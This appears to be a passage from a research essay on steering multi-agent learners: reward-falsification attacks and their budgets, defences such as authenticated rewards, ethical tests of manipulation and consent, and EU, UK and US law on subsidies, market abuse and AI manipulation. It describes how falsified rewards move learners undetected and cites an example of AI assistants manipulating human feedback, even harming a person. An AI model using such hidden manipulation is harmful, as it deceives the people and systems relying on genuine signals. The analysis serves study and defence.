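Only the last term depends on the attacker, and it shrinks to zero if ρ is below (φ + 1)/2. Without an attack, the squared distance falls as T^(−2α), where α = (1 − φ)/2 measures the speed of learning. The condition is therefore ρ < 1 − α, so agents that learn more slowly tolerate more false reporting.

The utility shift succeeds with a budget of order T^(1 − 2α/3), so no learners of speed α can withstand every attack of that size. The table gives the exponents of this upper bound and the lower bound for the three speeds that Yao and colleagues simulated.

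| Speed α | Rounds needed to cut the squared distance tenfold | Agents withstand budgets below | Attack succeeds with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100 times as many | T^0.75 | T^0.83 |
| 0.15 | about 2,200 times as many | T^0.85 | T^0.90 |
| 0.05 | 10 billion times as many | T^0.95 | T^0.97 |

Ignoring constants, agents that learn at the fastest possible speed (α = 1/4) withstand a total of about 32,000 in false reports over a million rounds, and about 100,000 is enough to move them. Yao and colleagues leave open what happens in between. By the direct count given earlier, the utility shift takes a total of T^(1 − α) in false reports. If that count is right, the gap closes and the threshold is T^(1 − α), which is T^0.75 for the fastest learners.

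This defence slows convergence so much that the slowest agents in the table would hardly converge in practice. An attacker could still move them with a budget that grows more slowly than T. The agents also need to estimate the total amount of false reporting in advance to choose the best step size. If they expect it to grow as T^0.75, the best choice is φ = 5/6, and cutting the squared distance tenfold then takes a million times as many rounds.

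Slower learning also delays planners, because a learner sees only that its reward has changed and can't tell a real bonus from a false report. In the stag hunt, the planner already has to spend about eight times as much as the attacker. A longer memory makes both spend more and leaves the planner at a disadvantage.

Speed and robustness conflict less when agents can see the payoff every action would have given. *Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games* (Tsuchiya and Ito, 2024) gives a method for two-player zero-sum games in which regret stays small if both players follow it. If they don't, regret grows only with the square root of their total deviation, which they don't need to know in advance. The method also extends to corrupted rewards. *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (Tsuchiya, Luo and Ito, 2026) achieves both speed and robustness for two players who don't know how large the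 payoffs are, but its version for more players lacks the same robustness. *Pointwise Convergence in Games with Conflicting Interest* (Zhou, Dong and Wang, 2025) proves that some related learners still converge to equilibrium if the players' total deviation is finite, but this doesn't cover lasting steering, where the total would grow without limit.

Low regret protects an agent's earnings, but it doesn't stop steering from changing what the group does. Unsteered agents spread the effect because they learn well and adjust to the steered agent. If someone steers firm 1 to 48 units, a rival with low regret will cut its output to 44, because that is now its best response.

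### Defences that can separate planners from attackers

Tang and colleagues tested three countermeasures against a participant who exploits leaked experiments. The victim can redraw its experiment after the leak, or privately toss another coin to decide whether to reverse it. The timing can also change so that the deceiver has only the previous round's information. In the simulations, each countermeasure returned the players to near their original equilibrium. The first two work only if the leak happens before the victim makes its final choice. If the deceiver can see the victim's actual output before choosing its own, only the change in timing helps.

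Masking experiments in this way doesn't protect against false reports, so the agent also needs a way to check that its rewards are genuine. With an authenticated reward channel, the source of the rewards cryptographically signs each record, so the agent can detect any later change. This doesn't help if the source is dishonest or if the attacker tampers with the record before the source signs it.

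An agent without such a channel could compare its reported profits with its bank account, but it would have to do so every round. Suppose the steerer holds firm 1 at 48 units and the firm experiments with one unit more or less. The steerer understates its profit by 0.2 at 47 units and overstates it by 0.2 at 49. These errors cancel over many rounds, so comparing annual totals would not reveal them.

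Agents could also reject any reward outside the normal range. Liu and Lai's limit would then apply, but the rule could block a planner's payments too. The insurance promises in Zhang and colleagues' scheme, for instance, can raise a player's total reward to twice the normal maximum, so the agents would have to treat openly announced payments separately.

| Defence | False reports | Leaked experiments | Open payments and fines |
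|---|---|---|---|
| Slower learning | Attacker must falsify more | Slower to take effect | Slower to take effect, so temporary payments cost more |
| Masked experiments | No effect | Blocked if the leak comes early enough | No effect |
| Authenticated rewards | Blocked if the payer is honest | No effect | No effect |
| Limits on the range of rewards | Some targets out of reach | No effect | May block large promises |

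Authentication distinguishes open steering from hidden steering. It comes closest to separating planners from attackers, because a planner can announce its bonus and sign it as a separate payment. But it would also stop a planner who deceives agents for their own good, and it would let through an attacker who pays real bribes.

Asking the steered agents for consent has a similar weakness. The two prisoners would gladly accept the mafia's terms, and firm 1's rivals would welcome a scheme that cut firm 1's output and raised prices.

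A defence can favour planners over attackers if it protects particular outcomes. In the stag hunt, the agents could use a short memory while they gather and a long one once they hunt together. A planner could then move them to the better equilibrium with a few payments, while an attacker would have to pay for much longer to move them back. But the agents must already know which outcome is worth protecting. If the two prisoners judged only by their own payoffs, they would protect the outcome the mafia wants.

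## Who may steer, and toward what ends

Yao and colleagues imagine a benevolent planner working "simply by incentivizing a single agent", but their method relies on false reports, so it isn't an incentive in the ordinary sense. A planner could move the three firms to the same outputs with an open fine or payment, yet most people would judge false reports, fines and payments differently. Many would also ask what right the planner has to move the firms at all.

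### Intentions and results

Planners and attackers differ most obviously in their aims, but a good aim doesn't ensure a good result or show that a scheme was justified. In the market of four firms with rising costs, a public firm that tried to maximize welfare lowered it, while the spiteful traveller in the van example saved the other nine most of their fare. Aims are also hard to check from outside, and sincere planners can disagree about whose welfare counts. Aims still matter because no scheme covers every situation. If conditions change and a subsidy starts to do harm, a planner who cares about welfare will want to correct it, so a steerer's aims may help show whether to trust it with a second scheme.

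Judging by total welfare avoids guessing at motives and gives everyone's gains and losses equal weight. However, the total doesn't depend on the method used. Lying to firm 1 leads to the same outputs as fining it, so a planner who cared only about the total would have no reason to prefer the honest method.

A defender of the total could reply that the lie does damage the example leaves out. The steerer understates firm 1's profit by 0.4 at 46 units and reports it correctly at 48. If the firm works out its costs from these figures, it will conclude that an extra unit costs 0.8 to make, when it costs 1. It might then accept an outside order at 0.9 per unit and lose 0.1 on each. That loss is real, but this reply makes the objection to lying depend on whether the firm happens to use the false figures for something else.

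The stricter standard of individual rationality requires that steering leave nobody worse off. The mafia boss's redesign of the prisoner's dilemma meets this standard if only the two prisoners count, but fails it if the mafia's future victims count too. If everyone counts, however, few changes in a market meet the standard, because a change in price usually hurts either buyers or sellers.

The standard also protects whatever arrangement already exists. Suppose the three firms have formed a cartel and make 40 units each. If a planner breaks up the cartel and they return to 45 each, the firms together lose 56.25 per round and consumers gain 95.6. To meet the standard, someone would have to repay the firms this lost profit, which came from overcharging. A defender of the standard could measure losses from a fairer starting point, such as the market without the cartel, but choosing that starting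 point requires a judgement about what each side is entitled to.

### Incentives and manipulation

Under the definition in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, 2022), an agent has an incentive to manipulate a target if it gains by influencing the target's action in a way that lowers the target's utility. If the influence leaves the target better off, Ward calls it an incentive to cooperate. In his example, two people want different mixes of two vaccines, and each has an AI assistant that learns its owner's preference from what the owner tells it. One assistant can poison the other person so that she gives no feedback, which changes what her assistant produces. This counts as manipulation because it leaves her worse off.

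Ward's definition fails for firm 1. The firm earns 105.6 instead of 101.25 when the planner falsifies its reports, so by this definition the planner is cooperating with the firm. Yet the planner is deceiving firm 1 about the firm's own profits and would have to stop if the firm found out. The definition also fails for the rivals. Each rival cuts its output by one unit and loses money, so the rivals count as manipulated even if the planner pays firm 1 openly and publishes the terms. By the same reasoning, a firm that bought a better machine and expanded would be manipulating its competitors.

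Philosophers more often identify manipulation by its means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists ten tactics that one person might use to influence another's choice, such as nagging her, making her doubt her own judgement, or threatening to withdraw his friendship. A reader can recognize these as manipulative without knowing whether the choice is good for her. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) describes manipulation as a means of getting a person to do something they were not initially inclined to do. This description doesn't require harm either, but on its own it would also cover an honest job offer. Under Noggle's narrower account from 1996, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions depart from those the manipulator considers right. This fits the false reports, because the steerer knows that 46 units would earn firm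 1 the most and leads it to believe otherwise.

For a learning agent, a practical test is whether it would behave the same way if it knew everything the steerer knows about its rewards. Under a real bonus or fine, it would still choose 48 units, because that really pays best. Under false reports, it would switch to 46. The participant in Tang and colleagues' work who exploits a rival's leaked experiments also fails the test, because a victim that understood what was happening would produce more.

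The test doesn't cover pressure, since Tonya may know that Irving is nagging her and give in anyway. It also can't distinguish a good incentive from a bad one, because an open bribe passes. If the steered agent is a simple program that averages its profits, it may have no judgement for the steerer to mislead. The steerer then deceives the owners who rely on the program.

Hidden steering also destroys evidence about what the target wants. Ward proves that if a manipulator can make a target behave in any way it likes, and the manipulator's choice doesn't depend on the target's preferences, then an observer can learn nothing about those preferences from the target's behaviour. Even when there is no manipulation, the observer can lose this information if they can't rule manipulation out. In the three-firm market the loss is only partial, but an outsider who knew the price formula and saw firm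 1 make 48 units and its rivals 88 would also infer a unit cost of 0.8. A regulator who relied on this figure would misjudge how much output is worth producing.

A planner that learns what agents want by watching them therefore has a practical reason not to manipulate them. Ward tries to build this reason into AI assistants by having them assume that all humans have similar values, so that each assistant learns more from observing other people than from silencing them. Rohin Shah objected in a comment that this reason is temporary at best, because an assistant that has learned enough no longer needs the information. Ward had raised the same problem himself, and it applies equally to a planner that is confident it already knows what everyone wants.

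### Consent

Honest incentives leave the steered agent free to refuse. An agent that accepts an offer usually expects to benefit, and it often knows more about its own circumstances than the planner does. Consent is therefore an attractive test of whether steering is acceptable, and it would rule out steering by false reports.

Ruth Grant, a political theorist at Duke University, thinks voluntariness isn't enough to make an incentive ethical. In *Ethics and Incentives* (2006), she argues that people treat it as the only question because they think of an incentive as a trade. She considers incentives a form of power, like coercion and persuasion, because people use them to get others to do what they want. She judges any use of that power by whether its purpose is legitimate, whether it is voluntary, and what it does to the character of the people involved.

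Both sides agree to a bribe, so voluntary agreement isn't enough to make an incentive legitimate. In the CFA Institute's *Untangling the Ethics of Incentives* (2012), Grant gives plea bargaining as a less obvious case. The prosecutor and the defendant both prefer the bargain to a trial, but either an innocent person pleads guilty or a guilty one gets less punishment than they deserve. Neither result serves the purposes of a criminal court. She applies the same reasoning to medical research that offers poor participants large payments, which critics often call coercive. Grant thinks the main question is whether researchers should ask anyone to undergo the procedure. If they should, she sees nothing wrong with offering money to those who need it most.

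Grant's standards work well for the two prisoners. The prisoners would accept the mafia boss's terms, but his purpose is to protect a criminal organization. The standards are harder to apply to the three firms because people disagree about whether a market should be steered toward low prices, high profits or neither, whereas courts have a widely accepted purpose. Applying her first standard therefore requires deciding who sets the goal.

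The standard of character matters most when the agents are people, because a learning program has no pride to hurt. In the Russell Sage Foundation's *An Interview with Ruth Grant*, Grant remarks that mice in a maze also have choices. People can find an incentive insulting because it implies that they wouldn't act for any better reason, and paying for blood can reduce the number of people willing to give it. A planner who pays a hunter to hunt stag expects her to continue without pay once her partner joins in, but if the payment makes her see hunting as a job, she may stop when it ends.

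Consent is much harder to get from agents the steerer influences indirectly. Firm 1's rivals lose money, so they have at least as strong a claim to be asked as firm 1, which gains. But ordinary competition doesn't require a competitor's permission, and if every affected party had a veto, the rivals could block any scheme that lowered prices and consumers could block any that raised them.

Grant distinguishes market forces from incentives "strictly speaking", which someone deliberately designs to influence behaviour, but she admits that the distinction is hard to draw. Steering through one agent is a borderline case, because the rivals respond to an ordinary market price but the planner has changed firm 1's rewards to move that price. The planner is using power over the rivals without offering them anything. It could give them a chance to object and treat silence as agreement, but Grant is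 wary of presuming consent in this way. She asks whether an employer should be free to spend part of a worker's salary in ways it thinks the worker would approve of, unless the worker objects. Requiring the agreement of a body that represents everyone affected, such as an elected council, avoids both presuming consent and giving each individual a veto, though a majority can still impose losses on a minority.

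### The fairness of acting through one agent

A planner who steers one of three identical firms favours either that firm or its rivals, for no reason to do with the firms themselves. When the agents differ, the planner may still choose one for reasons unrelated to what anyone deserves. For example, the best agent to pay may be the one with the most connections. Yao and colleagues remark that a clever attacker would favour an agent whose utility has a small smoothness constant L, because the result is easier to control, and the same is true for a planner.

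The planner could spread the effects across the firms by taking turns. If it pushed each firm up by 2 in turn for equal periods, every firm would lose about 1.5 per round on average, ignoring the time the market takes to settle after each change. Raising all three best responses at once by two thirds of a unit has the same effect. Steering all three is also cheaper, so in this market it is the better choice on both fairness and cost, provided the planner has access to all three firms.

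One argument for steering a single agent is that it interferes less with the others. The rivals' rewards remain genuine and nobody restricts their choices. On the ring road, one car smoothed the traffic for 20 other drivers without giving them any instructions, and they had no obvious reason to object. But agents who receive no instructions may also not know that anyone is steering them. Firm 1 can at least refuse a contract or dispute a fine. Its rivals see only a lower price, so they don't know there is a decision to challenge or whom to ask about it. A planner can easily correct this by telling the whole group about the scheme, as well as the agent it pays.

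### Would the scheme survive being announced?

An old test of whether an action is right also depends on telling everyone. In *Perpetual Peace*, Immanuel Kant held that actions affecting other people's rights are wrong "if their maxim", the principle a person acts on, "is incompatible with publicity", in the translation given by *Publicity (I)* (2009). If a policy works only while the people it affects don't know about it, that is probably because they would resist it if they knew.

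The hidden utility shift fails this test. If the planner told firm 1 that it was altering the firm's reports, the firm would ignore or correct them, and each firm would go back to 45 units. An open fine or bonus passes, and some schemes even depend on being public. The promise to compensate a hunter who goes after stag alone can reassure her only if she knows about it, and the hunters can count on each other only if both know about the promises. In the same essay, Kant approved of maxims that need publicity to succeed. But a blackmailer's threat also works only if the victim hears it, so this second test can't be sufficient.

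A common objection to the first test is that some legitimate plans need secrecy. The police can't announce the date of a raid, for example. Axel Gosseries's article on publicity in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the test applies only to the maxim, not to the action or its motives, so it may allow some secrecy. The police can say publicly that they raid criminal gangs without saying when. Similarly, a planner who is learning agents' preferences can announce that it varies payments at random without revealing which ones are tests. It can also publish its rule for paying agents without disclosing the most it would pay. An agent that knew the maximum could hold out for it, as the centre of the star network could.

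Passing the test proves less than failing it because, as Kant acknowledged, someone with overwhelming power has no need to hide his plans. Disclosure helps only if the people who hear about a scheme can do something about it. A cartel that controlled the whole market could announce that it was cutting output to raise prices, and customers would still have to pay.

It also matters whether the planner actually announces its scheme or only imagines doing so, because it can easily persuade itself that everyone would accept the scheme if they knew. David Luban, quoted by Gosseries, suggests that the best way to get officials to adopt policies that could withstand publicity is to make actual publicity more likely. For a planner, this would mean publishing the goal, the payments and the results, but not necessarily its analysis of who has the most influence, which would also help an attacker.

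### Authority and the choice of a measure

An authorized planner usually answers to whoever gave it authority, and people who learn about a scheme can often act through them to stop it. Often only an authorized planner can impose fines. But steering doesn't always require authority. Anyone may pay a traveller to take the cheaper van if the offer is honest, and few would expect them to have a public mandate. A planner with authority can also pursue a bad goal. For example, a regulator with full legal authority could count only the firms' profits and use taxes to make them produce the output a cartel would choose. Authority matters more when a planner can compel more and harm more people. Authority to steer should also include some control over the goal.

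Research on steering mostly takes the goal as given. In the model of Zhang, Farina and colleagues, the mediator usually starts with a target equilibrium, and the results concern how to reach it. When researchers need a measure of welfare, they usually choose one themselves. In *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025), a planner sets taxes for four simulated agents who gather wood and stone and build houses for income. The paper measures welfare as equality multiplied by productivity, and the agents had no say in that choice. Under this measure, an increase in equality from 0.5 to 0.6 makes up for the loss of a sixth of all output, a trade that some people would accept and others wouldn't.

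Letting the agents' own preferences decide can fail even in a very small group. Suppose the planner is choosing between three plans, each of which raises one firm's best response by 2 units, another's by 1 and the third's by 0. All three plans lead to the same total output and price, so consumers don't care which one the planner chooses. The firms' profits are as follows.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
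|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 103.3 | 94.6 | 99.0 |
| Firm 2 | 99.0 | 103.3 | 94.6 |
| Firm 3 | 94.6 | 99.0 | 103.3 |

Firms 2 and 3 prefer plan B to plan A, firms 1 and 3 prefer C to B, and firms 1 and 2 prefer A to C. Whichever plan the planner picks, two of the three firms prefer the same alternative to it.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. Shilov and colleagues' welfare measures rest on two further requirements: a rule must respect unanimous preferences, and it must compare two options only by how members rank those two. Any rule that meets all these conditions makes one member a dictator, whose preferences always prevail. A planner can escape this by using more information than rankings. Adding up profits, for instance, shows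 that the three plans are equally good for the firms as a group. But someone then has to decide that a unit of profit counts equally whoever earns it.

Zoë Hitzig argues that such decisions can go unnoticed. *The normative gap* (Hitzig, 2019) examines how economists helped Boston redesign its algorithm for assigning children to public schools. She argues that this kind of design can put an elaborate theory of ideal justice into practice, even though the designer's objective differs from the policymakers' goals. This can make it harder for the people affected to criticize a policy on moral grounds, so she warns that mechanism design may serve as a "technology of depoliticization". If a firm in the Cournot market complained about a tax of 3 per unit, a planner could truthfully reply that the tax equals the harm the firm's last unit does to others. The formula would already include the disputed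 decision to leave consumers out of "others".

A written objective can also make criticism easier. Maheshwari and colleagues' earlier paper states exactly what its planner maximizes, so readers can see that the planner leaves out consumers. An official using personal judgement might leave them out without anyone noticing. Hitzig's concern is most serious when the objective is secret or only specialists can understand it.

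### Letting the agents vote on the objective

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) propose in *Position* that the agents vote on what the planner should maximize. Their framework, Social Environment Design, repeats the following steps.

1. Each agent reports its preferences over a list of welfare measures. The list might include the sum of utilities, their geometric mean, and the utility of the worst-off agent.
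2. A voting rule turns the reports into one objective.
3. The planner chooses rules for the economy, such as tax rates, to maximize that objective. The framework can limit how far the rules may change in one round.
4. The agents act in their own interest under the new rules, and the next round starts from wherever they end up.

Voting on objectives differs from voting directly on policies. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues contrast it with work by Koster and colleagues in which participants choose between mechanisms by majority vote. Voting on objectives lets people express what they value without working out what each tax schedule would do. The framework also doesn't require majority rule.

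The paper illustrates its proposal with a game in which agents pick apples, which never grow back in an area that has been stripped. The planner taxes the harvest and shares the revenue equally. Its objective is η times the total harvest plus (1 − η) times the smallest individual harvest, where η is the average of the agents' selfishness on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper presents no experimental results, so it doesn't show whether the vote would improve anything.

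The voting rule in this example is questionable because it treats selfishness as a preference for a high total. If all the agents are completely selfish, η is 1 and the planner ignores the worst-off agent. But a selfish agent that picks few apples would gain from redistribution, so it has reason to want a low η.

Averaging also rewards exaggeration. Suppose three agents can report the η they want, and their true preferences are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. Honest reports give an average of 0.5. If the second agent reports 0.1 instead, the average becomes the 0.4 it wanted. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that reports may be untruthful and leave the problem to future work. The median is a partial solution for choices along a single line. It gives 0.4 here, and no agent can move it closer to its preference by lying, as long as each prefers values nearer to its ideal. The project's slides, *Social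 Environment Design (SED)*, describe a similar one-number choice, in which agents vote on a parameter p that selects a measure from a family that includes the average, the geometric mean and the worst-off agent's utility.

Arrow's problem returns when the agents choose from a longer list of unrelated measures. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues use his model for the vote, with welfare measures as the options, so the agents' rankings of measures can conflict just as the firms' rankings of plans can.

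Someone also has to write the menu of measures and decide who votes. If only the three firms vote, a measure that includes consumers has little chance. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues recognize that the framework depends on including everyone with a stake, and that the result mustn't overwhelm minority views. But their voting rule can also include the planner's own preferences, and it even allows an objective that ignores the participants entirely, such as auction revenue. A vote under such a rule would make the planner appear to have a mandate without limiting what it can do.

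Voters also need to know what each objective would lead to, and the proposal relies on simulation to predict it. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) points out that researchers often judge simulated societies by whether the agents' conversations seem plausible, which is a poor basis for conclusions about policy. The slides raise further questions, including how to measure an improvement when nobody knows people's true utilities and which decisions a planner should leave to the market.

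### The case for steering anyway

All these doubts could lead a planner to leave the agents alone, but that also has consequences. In Huang and colleagues' version of the stag hunt, two agents who keep gathering get 2 each per round, when they could get 5 each. If a planner could move them to the better outcome but doesn't, they stay in the worse one. Nobody chose the worse outcome through a fair procedure either, and it may have resulted only from the expectations the agents started with.

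Baumann (2022) argues in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* that unchecked self-interest can leave everyone worse off, as in arms races and climate change, and that societies have often improved matters by changing incentives, for example through police and courts. He tested a planner that observes simple two-player games, predicts how its rewards and punishments will affect each player's next learning step, and tries to increase the sum of the players' rewards. Players who began with a 25% chance of cooperating learned to cooperate in every game when the planner was present, but mostly learned to defect without it.

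A critic can reply that harming someone is worse than failing to help, so a planner needs more justification than a bystander. This objection is reasonable when steering creates losers, as it does in the Cournot market, but much weaker in the stag hunt, where both hunters gain and the planner can compensate the one who goes first. Another objection is that agents can sometimes escape a bad equilibrium without outside steering. Baumann himself lists reciprocity, reputation and social norms as ways in which people come to cooperate without a planner, and two hunters who can communicate may only need to talk. A planner should therefore have some reason to think that the agents can't solve the problem themselves, such as that they have been stuck for a long time.

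The case for steering is also stronger when the planner can stop once the group's behavior has changed, because it then no longer holds power over the group. A planner that must keep rewarding or fining players can later change its goal or pass its powers to someone with a worse goal. Baumann switched his planner off after 4,000 rounds of learning and let the players continue for another 4,000. In some games they kept cooperating, but in others cooperation required continued intervention, in amounts that fell over time.

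The agents' continued cooperation, however, does not show that they approve of the outcome. If two hunters keep hunting stag after the payments end, this shows only that neither gains by stopping alone, which was also true when they hunted hare. For the same reason, they would continue even if the chase trampled their crops and left both worse off than before. To learn whether they approve, the planner would have to ask them.

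## Laws and institutional rules for steering

No law regulates steering as such, but several bodies of law cover part of it. Examples of steering include a government subsidizing a single firm, a trader moving prices that other traders react to, and a lender paying a broker who is arranging a loan for someone else. Whether the law allows steering may depend on who does it, how, for what purpose or with what result. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules with people and companies in mind, so the rules fit less well when the steered agent is a program.

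### Public favours to a single firm

A government in the European Union that paid firm 1 to produce more would have to consider Article 107 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The article prohibits aid in any form from a member state or state resources if it distorts or threatens to distort competition by "favouring certain undertakings or the production of certain ..." and affects trade between member states. EUR-Lex's *Notion of State aid* calls state aid an objective legal concept, and Derenne explains in *Aide d'Etat* that the definition doesn't distinguish measures by their causes or aims. A good purpose matters only later, when the European Commission decides whether to approve the aid.

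A state can give a firm an advantage by paying it cash or by relieving it of costs it would normally bear, according to Lexxion's *Commission Notice on the Notion of State Aid*. In 1991 and 2007, Ireland issued tax rulings that let two Apple companies leave the profits from certain intellectual property licences out of their Irish tax base. The Commission put the benefit at €13 billion and ordered Ireland to recover it. A lower court annulled the order in 2020 because the Commission hadn't shown that Apple received a selective advantage, but the Court of Justice of the European Union restored it in its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-465/20 P* (2024). The dispute was largely about what to compare the companies' Irish branches with, and the Court of Justice compared them with the companies' own head offices outside Ireland, not with Apple's parent company in the United States.

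Whether Article 107 applies therefore depends on who is steering and on the effect, but the article covers only methods that use public resources. A bonus on every unit firm 1 makes would probably count as aid. Offering the same bonus to all three firms might count too, because it favours the production of certain goods. A fine that led to the same outputs would use no public money and give firm 1 no advantage, so the article would normally not apply.

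Software widens this gap. A public body could supply a pricing program to one firm and raise a reward inside it. The program would respond as it would to a real bonus, but no money would change hands. Recovering a subsidy may also fail as a remedy. Ireland could recover the tax, but if a temporary subsidy has moved a group of learners to a new equilibrium, they will stay there after the firm repays it.

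### Moving a trading robot's prices

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, in the consolidated text from EUR-Lex (2024), prohibits trades, orders and other behaviour that give "false or misleading signals" about the supply, demand or price of a financial instrument. It also prohibits holding a price "at an abnormal or artificial level", and a separate clause covers deception. The regulation explicitly covers manipulation that uses algorithms, but it is less clear what protection it gives an algorithm that is the target.

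The Supreme Court of Norway faced that question under an earlier EU directive with very similar wording. Two day traders had independently noticed a weakness in a trading robot run by the broker Timber Hill. The robot offered to buy and sell the same shares all day, at slightly different prices, and it moved both prices after every trade, however small.

Suppose the robot buys at 99 and sells at 101, and raises both prices by 1 after each sale. A trader buys 1,000 shares at 101, then four lots of ten at 102, 103, 104 and 105. The robot now offers to buy at 104. The trader sells it 1,000 shares at that price and the other 40 at 103, for a profit of 2,980 within minutes. The real traders made this kind of trade 42 and 30 times, and earned about 243,000 and 156,000 kroner before fees.

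In the Supreme Court of Norway's *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), all five judges agreed that the traders' small purchases fell within the wording of the ban, because they suggested demand that didn't exist and produced artificial prices. According to the presiding opinion, the rules focus mainly on effects because lawmakers expected intentions to be hard to prove. But the wording is so broad that it also covers an investor who splits a large order to hide its size. The judges therefore had to decide whether the traders' conduct deserved punishment, and they acquitted them by three votes to two.

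The majority gave weight to evidence that the market accepted the tactic. They also considered that it did little harm and that the two traders made real trades and told no lies. They reasoned that a company may find it worthwhile to automate its trading even if it loses some money to people who work out the pattern, and that criminal law should be slow to stop those people from adapting to it. The dissenting judges replied that a human trader would soon notice the constant losses and stop, whereas the robot couldn't correct itself, so the two traders carried on for months and gave the market false prices each time. The dissenters thought the traders should have reported the flaw to the regulator.

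A learning agent falls somewhere between the robot and the human. It would learn to stop losing money to the day traders, but it can't learn to correct for falsified rewards, because those are its only evidence about which actions are worthwhile.

In the United States, the case of Avraham Eisenberg shows how a rule against deception can fail when the target is a program. Prosecutors said he had taken $110 million from Mango Markets, a cryptocurrency platform run by self-executing code, after manipulating the price of a token. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reports that a judge overturned his convictions in May 2025. One reason, according to Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025), was that prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong district. On the wire fraud charge, the judge also found no material misrepresentation.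 The platform valued his collateral automatically, so nothing he said about it could have influenced the outcome. The law firm WeirFoulds cautions that the judge did not rule that people may do whatever the code permits.

The European regulation's exemptions depend partly on who is steering and why. It exempts central banks and governments when they trade to carry out monetary, exchange-rate or public debt policy. Anyone else accused of sending misleading signals must show that they had a legitimate reason and followed a practice that a regulator had already accepted. The criteria for acceptance include transparency and whether other participants can react in time. This defence doesn't apply to the separate offence of deception.

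One exemption comes close to permitting open steering. After a company issues shares, its bankers may support the price for a limited period and within price limits if they disclose the programme and report every trade to the regulator within seven trading days. The exemption would not protect a private planner who secretly moved prices for the public good. All these rules cover only financial instruments, emission allowances and related commodity contracts, so they don't apply to most goods sold on an online marketplace.

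### Secret payments to an intermediary

The UK's Bribery Act 2010 makes it a crime to offer someone an advantage to induce a person to perform certain functions improperly, including work that others expect that person to do impartially or in good faith. A victim can also sue for bribery in the civil courts under judge-made law.

The UK Supreme Court set the limits of that civil claim in August 2025, in *Hopcraft v Close Brothers*. Lenders had paid commissions to car dealers who arranged loans for their customers, and customers argued that these were bribes. The court held that a payment is a bribe in this sense only if the recipient owes the customer a fiduciary duty, meaning a duty of single-minded loyalty. The dealers owed no such duty, since they were also trying to sell the customers a car. Skadden's *UK Supreme Court Clarifies Rules on Fiduciaries, Bribery and Disclosure* (2025) notes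 that the standard for establishing a fiduciary duty is high, and advises brokers who may owe one to make sure customers know about and consent to commissions. CMS's *Secret commissions* (2025) explains that one customer still won because his relationship with the lender was "unfair" under consumer credit law.

Liability for civil bribery thus depends on whether the payment was made without informed consent and on the recipient's loyalties, not on whether the payment led to a better outcome. A manager who sets a firm's prices and secretly takes a steerer's payment betrays the firm. If the steerer instead changes the rewards of a program that sets those prices, the firm may lose just as much, but nobody has taken a bribe. The program's supplier might owe the firm a duty of loyalty, but after *Hopcraft* the firm would need strong evidence that the supplier had agreed to act only in the firm's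 interest.

### Sellers that share a pricing program

EU competition law prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" between firms that have the object or effect of restricting competition. A concerted practice can fall short of a contract, but it requires some contact or shared understanding. The leading case on software is the Court of Justice's 2016 decision in *Eturas*. The administrator of a Lithuanian travel booking system sent travel agencies a message saying that it would cap online discounts at 3%. The court held that sending the message didn't by itself prove that an agency had read it, but that agencies that knew about it could be presumed to have joined in unless they had publicly distanced themselves or had other evidence to the contrary.

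American courts also look for an agreement. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. The guests who sued had dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with each other, and the court found that the separate licences did not restrain competition between the hotels.

Lawmakers and regulators have since tightened the rules on shared algorithms. Under a settlement the Justice Department proposed in November 2025, the rent-pricing company RealPage may train its models on competitors' private data only when the data are at least a year old. Since January 2026, California has prohibited using a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also prohibits coercing anyone to adopt a price such an algorithm recommends.

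These rules leave room for a steerer who works through one agent. If someone falsifies firm 1's rewards so that it produces less, the firms gain as a group at consumers' expense, much as in a mild cartel. But firm 1 hasn't agreed to anything, and its rivals are only responding to the market, which competition law allows. An investigator who looked only for messages between the firms would find none.

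### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with the objective or effect of distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Act's preamble adds that the provider doesn't have to intend the harm, and that lawful, common advertising practices are not manipulative in themselves.

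The ban has applied only since February 2025, so courts have had little time to interpret it, and there is no leading case comparable to *Eturas*. As worded, the ban depends on both the method used and its effect. A benevolent purpose is not in itself a defence, but a planner whose deception causes no significant harm falls outside the ban.

A steerer who deceives only a program, such as one that sets prices, falls outside the ban too, because the ban protects the decisions of persons. The program's owner is a person and might have a case if the false figures led to a bad investment. The owner would also have to show that an AI system did the deceiving, and a short formula that subtracts 0.2 from each report might not count as an AI system.

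### Rules proposed for populations of agents

Researchers have begun to propose institutions that deal with agents as a group. The Cooperative AI Foundation's report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, distinguishes three ways groups of agents can fail (miscoordination, conflict and collusion) and argues that tests of single agents can miss all three. A platform that followed this advice would test a change to one agent's rewards on a simulated group before using it, and would watch how the other agents responded. The report surveys risks and research needs but doesn't settle who may change the rewards.

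In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Alan Chan and colleagues propose shared technical systems for linking an agent's actions to a legally responsible person or company, collecting reports of incidents, and letting a platform reverse an agent's actions. To trace steering through incentives, the platform would also need to record who changed an agent's rewards and when. Reversing a payment is easier than reversing its effect on an agent that has learned from it, so the platform should keep a copy of each agent's state from before the change. Even then, restoring one agent would not undo the other agents' adaptations to its altered behaviour.

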